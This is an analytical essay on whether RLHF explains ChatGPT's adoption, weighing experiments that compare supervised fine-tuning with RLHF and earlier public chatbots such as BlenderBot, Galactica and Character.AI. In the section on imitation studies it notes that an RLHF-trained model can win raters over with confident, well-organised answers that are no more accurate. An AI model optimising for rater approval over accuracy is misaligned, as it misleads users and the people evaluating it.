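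RLHF may also have made answers more varied. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, reports that text-davinci-002 tended to be more overconfident in one particular wording than text-davinci-003. People had expected the opposite when they thought the older model was trained with RLHF. A user who repeated a question was more likely to get the same answer from the older model.

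None of these tests involved a conversation of several turns, which is what Christiano and Habryka disagreed about. On single requests, the results are closer to Habryka's prediction when the prompt includes no examples and closer to Christiano's when it includes some. OpenAI's 2023 documentation described the two models as similar in capability but trained differently.

### OpenAI's rules on chatbots

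Altman recalled that OpenAI kept telling developers that people wanted to interact with its models through dialogue, and tried to get them to build a product for it. But OpenAI also restricted what they could build. If developers had been free to build a chat product, and either nobody had built one or the public had ignored it, we would have reason to doubt that a chat window was enough by itself.

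OpenAI said in its November 2021 announcement that it reviewed applications before they went live. Its review form required developers to confirm that they had read its guidelines on permitted uses. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, describes how this worked for a program that answered questions only from a prepared file. Under the guidelines, the program was "almost always approvable" because it had a narrow scope and produced no open-ended responses, but OpenAI still decided each case individually.

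ChatGPT as released would apparently have broken the rules that OpenAI set for its API customers. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone asked whether the API could power an open-ended conversational AI. The reply was no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or turn to it for medical or legal advice. *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, also on the forum, gives further reasons for the rules, including that a chatbot might encourage self-destructive behaviour or persuade users to believe harmful things about groups of people.

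The review is better documented than the ban. OpenAI described the review in an announcement, but the evidence for the ban is an undated, anonymous forum answer, so it is unclear how long the ban lasted or how strictly OpenAI enforced it. Altman may have been urging developers to build chat products while his staff rejected the most open-ended ones, or he may have had narrower products in mind.

OpenAI relaxed the review shortly before it launched ChatGPT. From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications, according to the list of changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies*. If the ban on open-ended chatbots also ended on 25 October, outside developers had five weeks to build something like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it.

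Developers would also have had to pay for each conversation. At $0.60 for fifteen exchanges, giving a million people one conversation each would have cost $600,000. Few start-ups could have spent that much without knowing whether people would use the chatbot, and charging for access would have tested demand for a paid product, not a free one. The lack of a popular GPT-3.5 chatbot before ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence about whether the public would have wanted one without RLHF.

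A free chat website built on text-davinci-002 in the summer of 2022 would have come close to the test Christiano and Habryka needed, though it would also have lacked ChatGPT's dialogue tuning.

### How much the interface explains

OpenAI's staff thought the dialogue tuning mattered. Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data "had a big positive impact on ChatGPT". Schulman said ChatGPT did about as well as earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use, partly because it was better at inferring what people meant and partly because they could get what they wanted by going back and forth. Going back and forth requires both a chat window and a model that handles follow-up messages well.

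Some of the dialogue tuning was done with RLHF. Leike said the people who compared ChatGPT's answers looked for some things specific to dialogue, such as asking a follow-up question when a request was unclear.

ChatGPT may have been able to take more of a conversation into account than text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, but the advantage was probably small. dao-ai's copy of the documentation lists a limit of 4,096 tokens for the chat model of March 2023 and 4,000 for the other two, a difference of about 70 words. The version of ChatGPT released in November 2022 may have had a different limit. ChatGPT did save users some work, since its page kept the turns apart and its hidden instructions identified the model as an assistant. In the Playground, users had to set up a conversation themselves.

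The reaction on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, gives a rough idea of how ChatGPT looked to people who could already use the API. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* (2022) shows 252 points for the post announcing text-davinci-003 and 408 for the one announcing ChatGPT two days later. DALL-E 2 had received 1,820 in April. These programmers evidently found ChatGPT more interesting than a new model in the API, but the ratio was far smaller than the ratio of ChatGPT's registrations to GPT-3's. That would make sense if much of the difference in registrations came from making the technology accessible to non-programmers. But points on a single post measure interest in an announcement, before most readers have had much time with the product.

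Even if the interface and free access account for most of the difference in sign-ups, RLHF could still explain a large share of ChatGPT's adoption. At the low end of the range, ChatGPT attracted people 40 times as fast as GPT-3 had. If RLHF doubled the number of first-week users, it explains half of them, and a better base model, dialogue tuning, the chat window, the price and publicity account for the remaining factor of 20. If RLHF raised the number by only 10%, it explains about 9% of them, and the other causes account for a factor of about 36. The sign-up figures are much too rough to distinguish between these cases.

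## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with RLHF

Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about how good ChatGPT would have been if OpenAI had tuned GPT-3.5 only on example dialogues. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of ChatGPT with such a version. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tuned the same base model with and without RLHF and had people, or another model, judge the answers.

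### InstructGPT

The InstructGPT experiment is the most relevant of these because OpenAI later tuned ChatGPT in nearly the same way. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from API customers who were trying an earlier, supervised version of InstructGPT in the Playground. They used at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. About 57% of the prompts were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and over 96% of the data was in English.

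The labelers had passed a screening test on how they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. For most comparisons, only one of them judged the answers. OpenAI also hired a second group who had not taken the test or produced any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had learned more than its trainers' preferences.

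Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3 after both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, using models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. To give prompted GPT-3 a fair chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt. The team scored each model by how often labelers preferred its answers to those of the supervised 175-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 alone scored lowest, followed by prompted GPT-3, the supervised models, and the models trained with RLHF.

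In the best-known result, labelers preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, however, so the result reflects their combined effect. Untuned GPT-3 was also a weak baseline, because it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. Ouyang and colleagues picked this prompt to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed in this way.

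The largest InstructGPT model beat each of its opponents by the following margins.

| Opponent (all with 175 billion parameters) | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations | 73.4% (±2) |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on FLAN | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on T0 | 79% (±4) |

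OpenAI fine-tuned one model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, which are collections of public language-processing tasks. Both models did worse than the one trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, so the content of the examples mattered more than their number. Any claim about whether supervised fine-tuning can replace RLHF therefore depends on which examples the developers use.

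### How much of InstructGPT's gain came from RLHF

Win rates can't simply be added or subtracted, but they can be converted into gaps that can. If labelers prefer one model to another with probability $p$, the gap between the two is

$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is the same scale that the reward model uses for its scores. The gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The gap between InstructGPT and the supervised model is ln(0.734/0.266), or 1.01. On these figures RLHF accounts for about 59% of the gain over GPT-3 and supervised fine-tuning for the other 41%.

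This estimate of RLHF's share is probably too high. InstructGPT beat the supervised model slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3, which would suggest that prompted GPT-3 is better than the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues ranked the supervised model higher. If their ranking is right, InstructGPT's lead over the supervised model can't exceed its lead over prompted GPT-3, which is 0.90, and RLHF's share is at most about 52%. The error margins on these win rates would allow a somewhat larger share.

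Comparisons with FLAN and T0 allow another estimate. Labelers preferred FLAN to the supervised baseline 29.8% of the time, and T0 26.8% of the time. Subtracting the baseline's lead over each model from InstructGPT's lead over the same model implies that InstructGPT beat the baseline only 58% to 60% of the time. RLHF's share is then between 18% and 24%.

The discrepancy may come from the 73.4% figure. It appears in the introduction to the first version of the paper as a win rate against "our baseline", a term that elsewhere in the paper refers to the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues left it out of the introduction when they published the paper at a conference later that year. The gaps may also not be additive, since labelers may have preferred different models for different reasons. On these figures, RLHF could have produced anything from a fifth to three fifths of the gain, and supervised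 fine-tuning the rest.

The comparison may also be unfair to supervised fine-tuning. The RLHF model benefited from rankings on 33,000 prompts in addition to the demonstrations on 13,000 prompts that both models used. Without RLHF, OpenAI could have paid the same labelers to write more demonstrations. Whether this would have helped depends on how quickly extra demonstrations stop improving the model.

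### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of using human comparisons to train LLaMA 7B, an open Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers. For another 10,000 instructions, crowd workers compared pairs of the model's answers, and the researchers trained it further on the results. Crowd workers then compared each version with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

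| Version of LLaMA 7B | How often crowd workers preferred it to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| Supervised, then more supervised training on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% |
| Supervised, then more supervised training on answers that a reward model picked | 45.7% |
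| Supervised, with a reward model choosing the best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| Supervised, then RLHF with PPO | 55.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced 38 of the 49 percentage points gained. On the scale used above for InstructGPT, it produced about 85% of the gain and RLHF produced the other 15%. The same calculation implies that crowd workers would have preferred the RLHF model's answers to the supervised model's about 61% of the time, close to the lower estimates for InstructGPT.

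Using five times as many examples did not improve the results, so extra demonstrations might not have helped OpenAI much either. Training the model on whichever answer people had preferred did not help either. OpenAI used a similar method for text-davinci-002, but kept only answers with the highest possible rating.

Having a reward model choose among finished answers worked better, and Dubois and colleagues got about the same result with 16 answers as with 1,024. But a company that did this would have to generate 16 answers for every one it showed, and OpenAI could hardly have done that for a free chatbot that was already short of processors. RLHF has a large practical advantage because it does the extra computation during training instead of every time the chatbot answers.

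It is less clear that the reinforcement learning itself was necessary. Dubois and colleagues also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO. When language models replaced the human judges, DPO and PPO each won 46.8% of comparisons. DPO was not available to OpenAI in 2022, but the tie suggests that much of RLHF's benefit came from the training comparisons rather than the algorithm.

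RLHF also made the answers longer, from an average of 278 characters for the supervised model to 637 for the PPO model. (The paper gives the second number in tokens, but Dubois and colleagues had capped answers at 300 tokens, so it must be in characters.) Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the supervised model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a sentence or so about each.

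The crowd workers preferred longer answers, which can greatly change a win rate. They ranked the small PPO model above ChatGPT, which won 52.9% of its comparisons after Dubois and colleagues told it to stay under 1,000 characters. In a similar automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% and the PPO model 44%. Some of RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect a preference for length. But longer answers can also be more useful, so it would be wrong to discount the whole advantage.

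### Llama 2

Meta tuned its Llama 2 chat models on a much larger scale, using 27,540 supervised examples and 1.4 million comparisons, according to *Llama 2* (2023). It stopped collecting supervised examples after checking 180 of them and finding that the supervised model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones.

This suggests a limit to supervised fine-tuning that could have held back a ChatGPT built without RLHF. Once a model writes about as well as the people who write its examples, imitating them can't improve it much. Those people may still be able to tell which of two answers is better, and a model can learn from their choices. If GPT-3.5 had reached this point by 2022, paying for more written dialogues would have been a poor substitute for collecting rankings.

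Meta trained a supervised version of Llama 2 and then five successive RLHF versions, collecting new comparisons along the way. Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety only after the third round of RLHF, as scored by Meta's own reward models. Those scores are biased in Llama 2's favor because Meta had trained it to score well on them, so Meta repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The latest version's lead was smaller, but it still beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time.

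People judged the final model less favourably. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each, the 70-billion-parameter model beat the March 2023 version of ChatGPT 36% of the time, tied 31.5% of the time and lost 32.5% of the time. The prompts included no programming or reasoning, and raters judged only the last answer in each conversation. The result puts the finished Llama 2 roughly level with ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how far behind raters would have placed a supervised version.

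In the first few rounds, Meta had the chatbot write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on those the reward model scored highest, without using PPO. The gains in these rounds must have come from the comparisons and the reward model. In AlpacaFarm, much the same method barely improved on supervised fine-tuning (45.7% against 44.3%), but Dubois and colleagues used a far smaller model and far fewer comparisons, and collected no new ones between rounds.

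RLHF didn't improve everything. Meta's third RLHF version was worse at writing rhymes than earlier ones, which is a reason to doubt that RLHF taught text-davinci-003 to rhyme. The early RLHF versions also tended to stop following an instruction, such as to act as a particular person, after a few turns of conversation. Training on rankings hadn't fixed this, so Meta fine-tuned the model on artificial dialogues in which the instruction continued to apply. The model could then follow an instruction for more than 20 turns.

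### Helpful answers and harmful ones

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports separate results for helpfulness and harmlessness. On requests for help, annotators preferred the RLHF model's answer 44% of the time and the supervised model's 30%. On English prompts that tested for harmful answers, they preferred the RLHF model's answer 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5%. The table counts the remaining cases as ties, worth half a win each, to make these results roughly comparable with the others.

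| Experiment | How often people preferred RLHF to supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, from the first version of the paper | 73% |
| InstructGPT, inferred from the FLAN and T0 results | 58–60% |
| AlpacaFarm, inferred from results against text-davinci-003 | 61% |
| *Secrets of RLHF*, helpfulness | 57% |
| *Secrets of RLHF*, harmlessness | 79% |

For ordinary requests, most of these estimates are close to 60%. If ChatGPT was similar, then in about six out of ten comparisons raters would have preferred it to a version tuned only on dialogues. That fits Christiano's prediction of a modest margin better than Habryka's prediction of a clear win, though the 73% figure would favour Habryka if it is correct.

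Habryka also expected RLHF's advantage to be greatest in avoiding bad answers, which fits the *Secrets of RLHF* results but not InstructGPT's. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts likely to draw out toxic text, the supervised model was the least toxic. They suspected that it was writing very short or broken answers, since labelers also liked its answers least on this test. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

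The two experiments' results probably differ because their raters rewarded different things. During InstructGPT's training, labelers put helpfulness first, so RLHF made the model better at doing what users asked, even when they asked for abusive text. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse many such requests, so the *Secrets of RLHF* result is the better guide to ChatGPT. However, its 79% win rate was measured on typical test prompts rather than hostile users' best attempts.

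### LIMA

The strongest evidence that a chatbot could do without RLHF came in May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no human comparisons. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 in the tone of a helpful assistant, and took the other 50 from an existing set of language tasks.

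Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, Bard's in 58%, Claude's in 46% and GPT-4's in 43%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57% of cases.

LIMA's better result against text-davinci-003 can't be credited to supervised fine-tuning over RLHF alone, because LIMA started from LLaMA and text-davinci-003 from GPT-3.5. The comparison doesn't show how much either base model contributed. Zhou and colleagues also wrote most of the test prompts, and they acknowledged that the writers of the training and test prompts had been in contact, which may have made the test easier for LIMA.

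A comparison with the same base model is more informative. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, another chatbot, and people tended to prefer LIMA, which was fine-tuned on a fiftieth as many. In further tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, more varied prompts and better answers both helped, but more examples of the same sort did not. A small team could therefore get good results from supervised fine-tuning by choosing its examples carefully, and OpenAI had the staff and money to do this in 2022.

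LIMA's results on conversation support Christiano's claim that supervised dialogues would have been enough. LIMA could hold a coherent conversation over several turns even with no dialogues among its training examples, and adding 30 handwritten dialogues made its conversations much better. OpenAI's trainers wrote whole conversations for ChatGPT, so a version without RLHF would probably have handled follow-up questions well.

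A ChatGPT trained only with supervised fine-tuning might have been less reliable. When Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of LIMA's answers, they found half of them excellent, but six failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten in which the user had malicious intent. These samples are small, and only 13 of the training examples dealt with such requests, so a company preparing a public launch could have done better by writing more of them. LIMA shows that supervised fine-tuning can produce a chatbot that people like, but it is much weaker evidence that a company could have kept such a chatbot open to the public.

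### Why Alpaca and Vicuna are poor evidence against RLHF

Alpaca and Vicuna, two chatbots that researchers built on LLaMA in early 2023, also seemed to do well without RLHF. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. But both had learned by imitating answers from OpenAI models that had already gone through RLHF.

Alpaca and Vicuna were trained to imitate answers from OpenAI models, so if rankings had made those answers clearer, longer or more cautious, those qualities were in the training data. Their developers got many of the effects of RLHF without paying for it. If OpenAI had never used RLHF, the answers available to copy would have been different and probably worse, so we can't infer from these two chatbots how well ChatGPT would have done without it.

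The same problem affects AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues took their supervised examples from Alpaca's data, so their supervised model already had some of RLHF's effects, and the 15% they found for RLHF may be too low. The problem could also affect the hypothetical ChatGPT without RLHF. OpenAI's trainers used a model's suggestions when they wrote their dialogues, and if that model had gone through RLHF, the supervised data would have included some of its traits.

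In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how much a model gains from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers. They collected answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on a website, and used them to fine-tune models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

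On tests with known right answers, however, the copies did no better than the untuned models they came from, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Training on more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger base model did. In one example, ChatGPT and a copy each explained a technical point about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right while the copy's was completely wrong.

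Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation had transferred ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and that crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time had missed the errors. But they found that a model that imitated ChatGPT on only one type of factual question did improve a lot on that type.

This finding weakens the ratings evidence on both sides of the dispute. LIMA may have done well partly because people mistook its assistant-like style for knowledge. RLHF trains a model to produce whatever raters prefer, so an RLHF model can also win comparisons with confident, well-organised answers that are no more accurate.

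### What tuning did to exam scores

To test whether RLHF made GPT-4 more capable, OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after tuning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score of 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Individual scores moved in both directions, with an American chemistry olympiad rising from 51.7% to 63.3% and SAT math falling from 91.4% to 86.2%.

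OpenAI compared a base model with a finished model that it labelled "RLHF", so the result reflects the effect of tuning as a whole. It can't show whether RLHF did more than supervised fine-tuning. A multiple-choice exam also tests little of what tuning is for, because the question is already in a standard form and the answer is a single letter, which gives a base model little opportunity to go off topic. OpenAI left out the written questions because its way of collecting answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

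The base model may have known as much as the tuned one, but people would have had more trouble getting it to use that knowledge in a written answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and RLHF used about 12 times as much as supervised fine-tuning.

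Direct benchmark comparisons of the two methods also give mixed results. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that RLHF raised a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 979 to 1,068 on one instruction-following test and lowered it from 0.20 to 0.15 on another. If RLHF attracted users to ChatGPT, it probably did so by making answers more pleasant or easier to get, since there is little evidence that it gave the model new knowledge.

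### Research since 2025

More recent work still credits RLHF with better answers, but some of it doesn't compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes RLHF as having significantly improved language models' helpfulness, truthfulness and controllability, but doesn't separate that improvement from what supervised fine-tuning had already achieved.

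Another review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), explains why the two might differ. Good example answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. People can choose between two answers more easily than they can write a good one. This argument is plausible for creativity, since copying one good poem may teach a model little about what makes poems good. It is less convincing for tone, because Zhou and colleagues set out to teach LIMA a consistent tone with a few hundred examples and apparently succeeded.

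*RLSR* (2025) reports in its title that reinforcement learning with a "supervised reward" outperformed supervised fine-tuning at following instructions. If reinforcement learning can improve a model when the reward comes from supervised data, some of RLHF's advantage may not depend on human rankings. But in AlpacaFarm, DPO, which learns from rankings without reinforcement learning, tied with PPO, which suggests that the advantage comes from the rankings. Both could contribute, and how much each does may depend on the model and the data.

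Researchers have not settled how much of RLHF's benefit comes from the comparisons, the reinforcement learning, or longer answers. This matters less for explaining ChatGPT's adoption, since ChatGPT combined all three, than for engineers choosing a substitute for RLHF. A company that did without PPO but kept the comparisons, as Meta did in its early rounds, might have lost very little.

Even well-designed newer experiments can also mislead about 2022. Developers now start from much stronger base models and have years of chatbot output to train on, some of it already in the pretraining text. Supervised fine-tuning may work better in these conditions than it would have for OpenAI then.

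### From ratings to adoption

All these experiments measured which answers raters preferred, which is very different from measuring whether people would decide to use a product. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their labelers had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the customers wanted. The customers were not typical of the public either, since for most of the project OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

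Raters also see two answers side by side, while a ChatGPT user sees one and needs to know only whether it is good enough. Win rates don't measure this, so the same win rate can correspond to very different user experiences.

Raters could prefer an RLHF chatbot to a supervised one 60% of the time for different reasons. Both chatbots might always give useful answers, with the RLHF chatbot's a little better organised. Few users would leave the supervised chatbot in that case. Alternatively, the supervised chatbot might give useless answers to 20% of questions, all of which the RLHF chatbot answers well, while raters are evenly split on the other 80%. The win rate would still be 60% (20% plus half of 80%), but someone who asked the supervised chatbot five questions would have a 67% chance of getting at least one useless answer, so many more people might give up on it.

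LIMA failed in six of 50 answers, which suggests that a supervised chatbot would have had at least some failures of the second kind. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't report how often an RLHF version of the same model would have failed.

Errors that raters miss could affect users later. Someone trying a chatbot for fun may be as easily impressed as Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers were, and may share an answer that is fluent and wrong, but someone who relies on it for homework or programming will eventually find the errors. A tuning method that mainly improved style could therefore attract many first-time users and do little to keep them, while one that reduced failures could attract fewer but keep more of them. A company would have to give different versions to different users and count how many came back to tell which of these RLHF did.

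## Other chatbots: released early, held back, or released later

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta and a start-up called Character.AI had put free chatbots on the web, and Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had built others that they kept from the public. Each shared some of the features that might explain ChatGPT's adoption and lacked others. The public ones show what people did with a chatbot, which the experiments with raters could not. But these comparisons are much less controlled than the experiments, because the companies differed in their underlying models, their reputations and the purposes of their chatbots.

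| Chatbot | Opened to the public | Underlying model | Tuning | Price and access | Reception and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | 5 August 2022 | OPT-175B | Supervised fine-tuning, with a separate safety filter | Free website for adults in the US | 70,000 conversations in about three days; headlines about offensive replies |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | Its own, size undisclosed | Undisclosed | Free website | Over a billion words a day by 5 December 2022 |
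| Galactica (Meta) | Mid-November 2022 | Its own, 120 billion parameters | None after pretraining | Free demo | Meta withdrew it after three days |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Dialogue tuning, including RLHF | Free website | Over a million registered users in five days |
| LaMDA (Google) | Held back | Its own, 137 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning, with ranking and filtering based on human ratings | No general access | Near human level on some ratings, but not on safety |
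| Sparrow (DeepMind) | Held back | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | No general access | Raters preferred it to untuned versions |
| Claude (Anthropic) | March 2023 | Its own, size undisclosed | Dialogue tuning, including RLHF | Businesses and partners first, free website from July 2023 | Little public use at first |
| Bard (Google) | March 2023 | At first a small version of LaMDA | Dialogue tuning, including RLHF | Free, at first with a waiting list | Less web traffic than Character.AI in June 2023 |
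| DeepSeek's app | January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly on human preferences | Free | Top free iPhone app in the US within weeks |

### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 with a free chat window almost four months before ChatGPT launched. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe building it from OPT-175B, an openly available model the same size as GPT-3, and fine-tuning it on public dialogue collections and crowd workers' corrections to earlier chatbots' replies. In tests on smaller models, adding training on the workers' good-or-bad ratings raised the share of good replies from 42% to 47% for one model and from 57% to 59% for another. The released version did not yet use this method, so it had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

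A separate classifier checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's. If it judged either to be unsafe, BlenderBot changed the subject.

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, reported 70,000 conversations three days after the launch, in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). The press paid more attention to what the chatbot had said. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported signs of antisemitism and uncertainty about whether Joe Biden was president. Meta had warned that BlenderBot could make offensive comments (Fortune, 2022), and Pineau defended public demos as necessary for building better chatbots.

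Users flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, or about 290 of the 260,000 messages in Pineau's figures, but the true rate was probably higher. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues had crowd workers assess conversations that users had agreed to share. About 30% of participants had been abusive or had tried to provoke the chatbot, and 2.4% of the replies they received were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% for everyone else. If both groups received the same number of replies per person, about 1.1% of all replies were inappropriate, ten times the rate that users flagged.

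BlenderBot seems to have had about as much use in the United States at launch as ChatGPT did. It had roughly 23,000 conversations a day there in its first three days, while Similarweb estimated 153,000 visits to ChatGPT worldwide on its launch day. If between a tenth and a fifth of those visits came from the US, ChatGPT had 15,000 to 31,000 American visits that day. The comparison is rough because visits and conversations are different measures.

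Use of the two chatbots then diverged. ChatGPT averaged 2.2 million visits a day over its first week. Xu and colleagues eventually collected 353,000 conversations from BlenderBot's users, which would have taken just over two weeks at BlenderBot's opening rate. That total leaves out people who declined to share their conversations, but unless Meta stopped collecting in August, use must have fallen. A free text box and Meta's publicity were enough to attract BlenderBot's first visitors, but those visitors evidently recruited far fewer others than ChatGPT's did.

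The quality of the answers is one likely reason. In ordinary conversations, Xu and colleagues' crowd workers judged 85% of BlenderBot's replies to be good. The shared conversations averaged about 18 messages, nine from the chatbot. If each reply had an independent 85% chance of being good, only 23% of conversations of that length would have had no bad replies. BlenderBot also gave people less to share. Its fine-tuning covered answering questions, small talk and practical tasks, but not the songs, essays and debugged code that ChatGPT users shared.

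Much of this gap probably came from the underlying model. In a test by Shuster and colleagues, OPT-175B gave good replies 43% of the time when prompted with examples, and BlenderBot's fine-tuning raised this to 65%. OPT was also trained on about 180 billion tokens, compared with at least 300 billion for GPT-3, and GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-3. BlenderBot's failure to spread therefore fits Christiano's view that earlier chatbots had weak underlying models, but it can't show how a supervised chatbot built on GPT-3.5 would have done.

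### Galactica

Meta tried again in mid-November 2022 with a free demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work. Its developers trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). They mixed some examples of tasks into this training but did not tune the model afterwards. Galactica was not weak for its intended purpose, scoring 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3 model.

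Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days of complaints that it produced plausible falsehoods and sometimes offensive text. Its lead author later said that his team of eight had been overstretched and had released "a base model without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The team had released the demo partly to learn what scientists would ask, so that it could use their questions for instruction tuning and RLHF.

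Galactica is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a capable model that it had not tuned. It supports the idea that tuning can explain adoption by allowing a product to stay available. But ChatGPT also produced false statements, and OpenAI kept it running. Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica's output contained fewer fabrications than that of other models because of its scientific training. She attributed the trouble to people expecting a tool that would write their papers, which was more than a research project could do. She was defending her own laboratory's work, but her explanation is plausible, since a false statement matters more in a scientific article than in a song.

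Galactica's makers had put four disclaimers on the demo, but these alone did not protect it. The makers complained that journalists had asked it about subjects outside science. A tuned model could have declined some of those requests, though supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to decline as well as RLHF can.

Meta kept BlenderBot, a supervised chatbot with a safety filter, open through a weekend of headlines about antisemitism. Three months later, it withdrew the demo of an untuned model within days. The comparison is useful because the same company ran both demos, and it is some evidence against Habryka's view that a public chatbot needed RLHF to survive.

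Meta's experience with BlenderBot is weak evidence because BlenderBot was a small research demo. At its initial rate of use, assuming nine replies per conversation and 1.1% of replies inappropriate, it would have produced about 2,300 inappropriate replies a day. With ChatGPT's average first-week traffic, it would have produced more than 200,000. Meta might not have tolerated that many, and its experience doesn't show whether OpenAI would have.

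### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google, where they had helped create LaMDA, to get chatbots to as many people as possible. They opened a free public beta of Character.AI in September 2022. Its users talk to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own characters. According to Digital Trends, a later version let people start a conversation before signing up and had a paid subscription with faster replies.

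Character.AI is the only one of the three earlier releases that grew quickly. It logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in its first three weeks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, a Washington Post report from October 2022. On 5 December Bello (2022), apparently a member of staff, announced that it was generating more than a billion words a day and that users had created 350,000 characters. Even if the earlier figure was as high as 900,000 and every interaction was a 2,000-word conversation, that would be fewer than 90 million words a day, so use must have grown more than tenfold in about two months. ChatGPT, released five days before Bello's announcement, may have contributed to the growth but probably didn't cause most of it.

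It is hard to estimate how many people used Character.AI from the billion words a day it generated. If a typical user received 2,000 to 10,000 words a day, it had 100,000 to 500,000 daily users. ChatGPT had passed a million registrations by the same date.

Character.AI did not explain how it had tuned its models, so it is unclear whether this growth happened without RLHF. Bello wrote that staff had "trained/aligned" the models from scratch, without using OpenAI's API. "Aligned" implies some tuning after pretraining, but that could have been supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or something else. Shazeer told the Washington Post that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form", which suggests light tuning.

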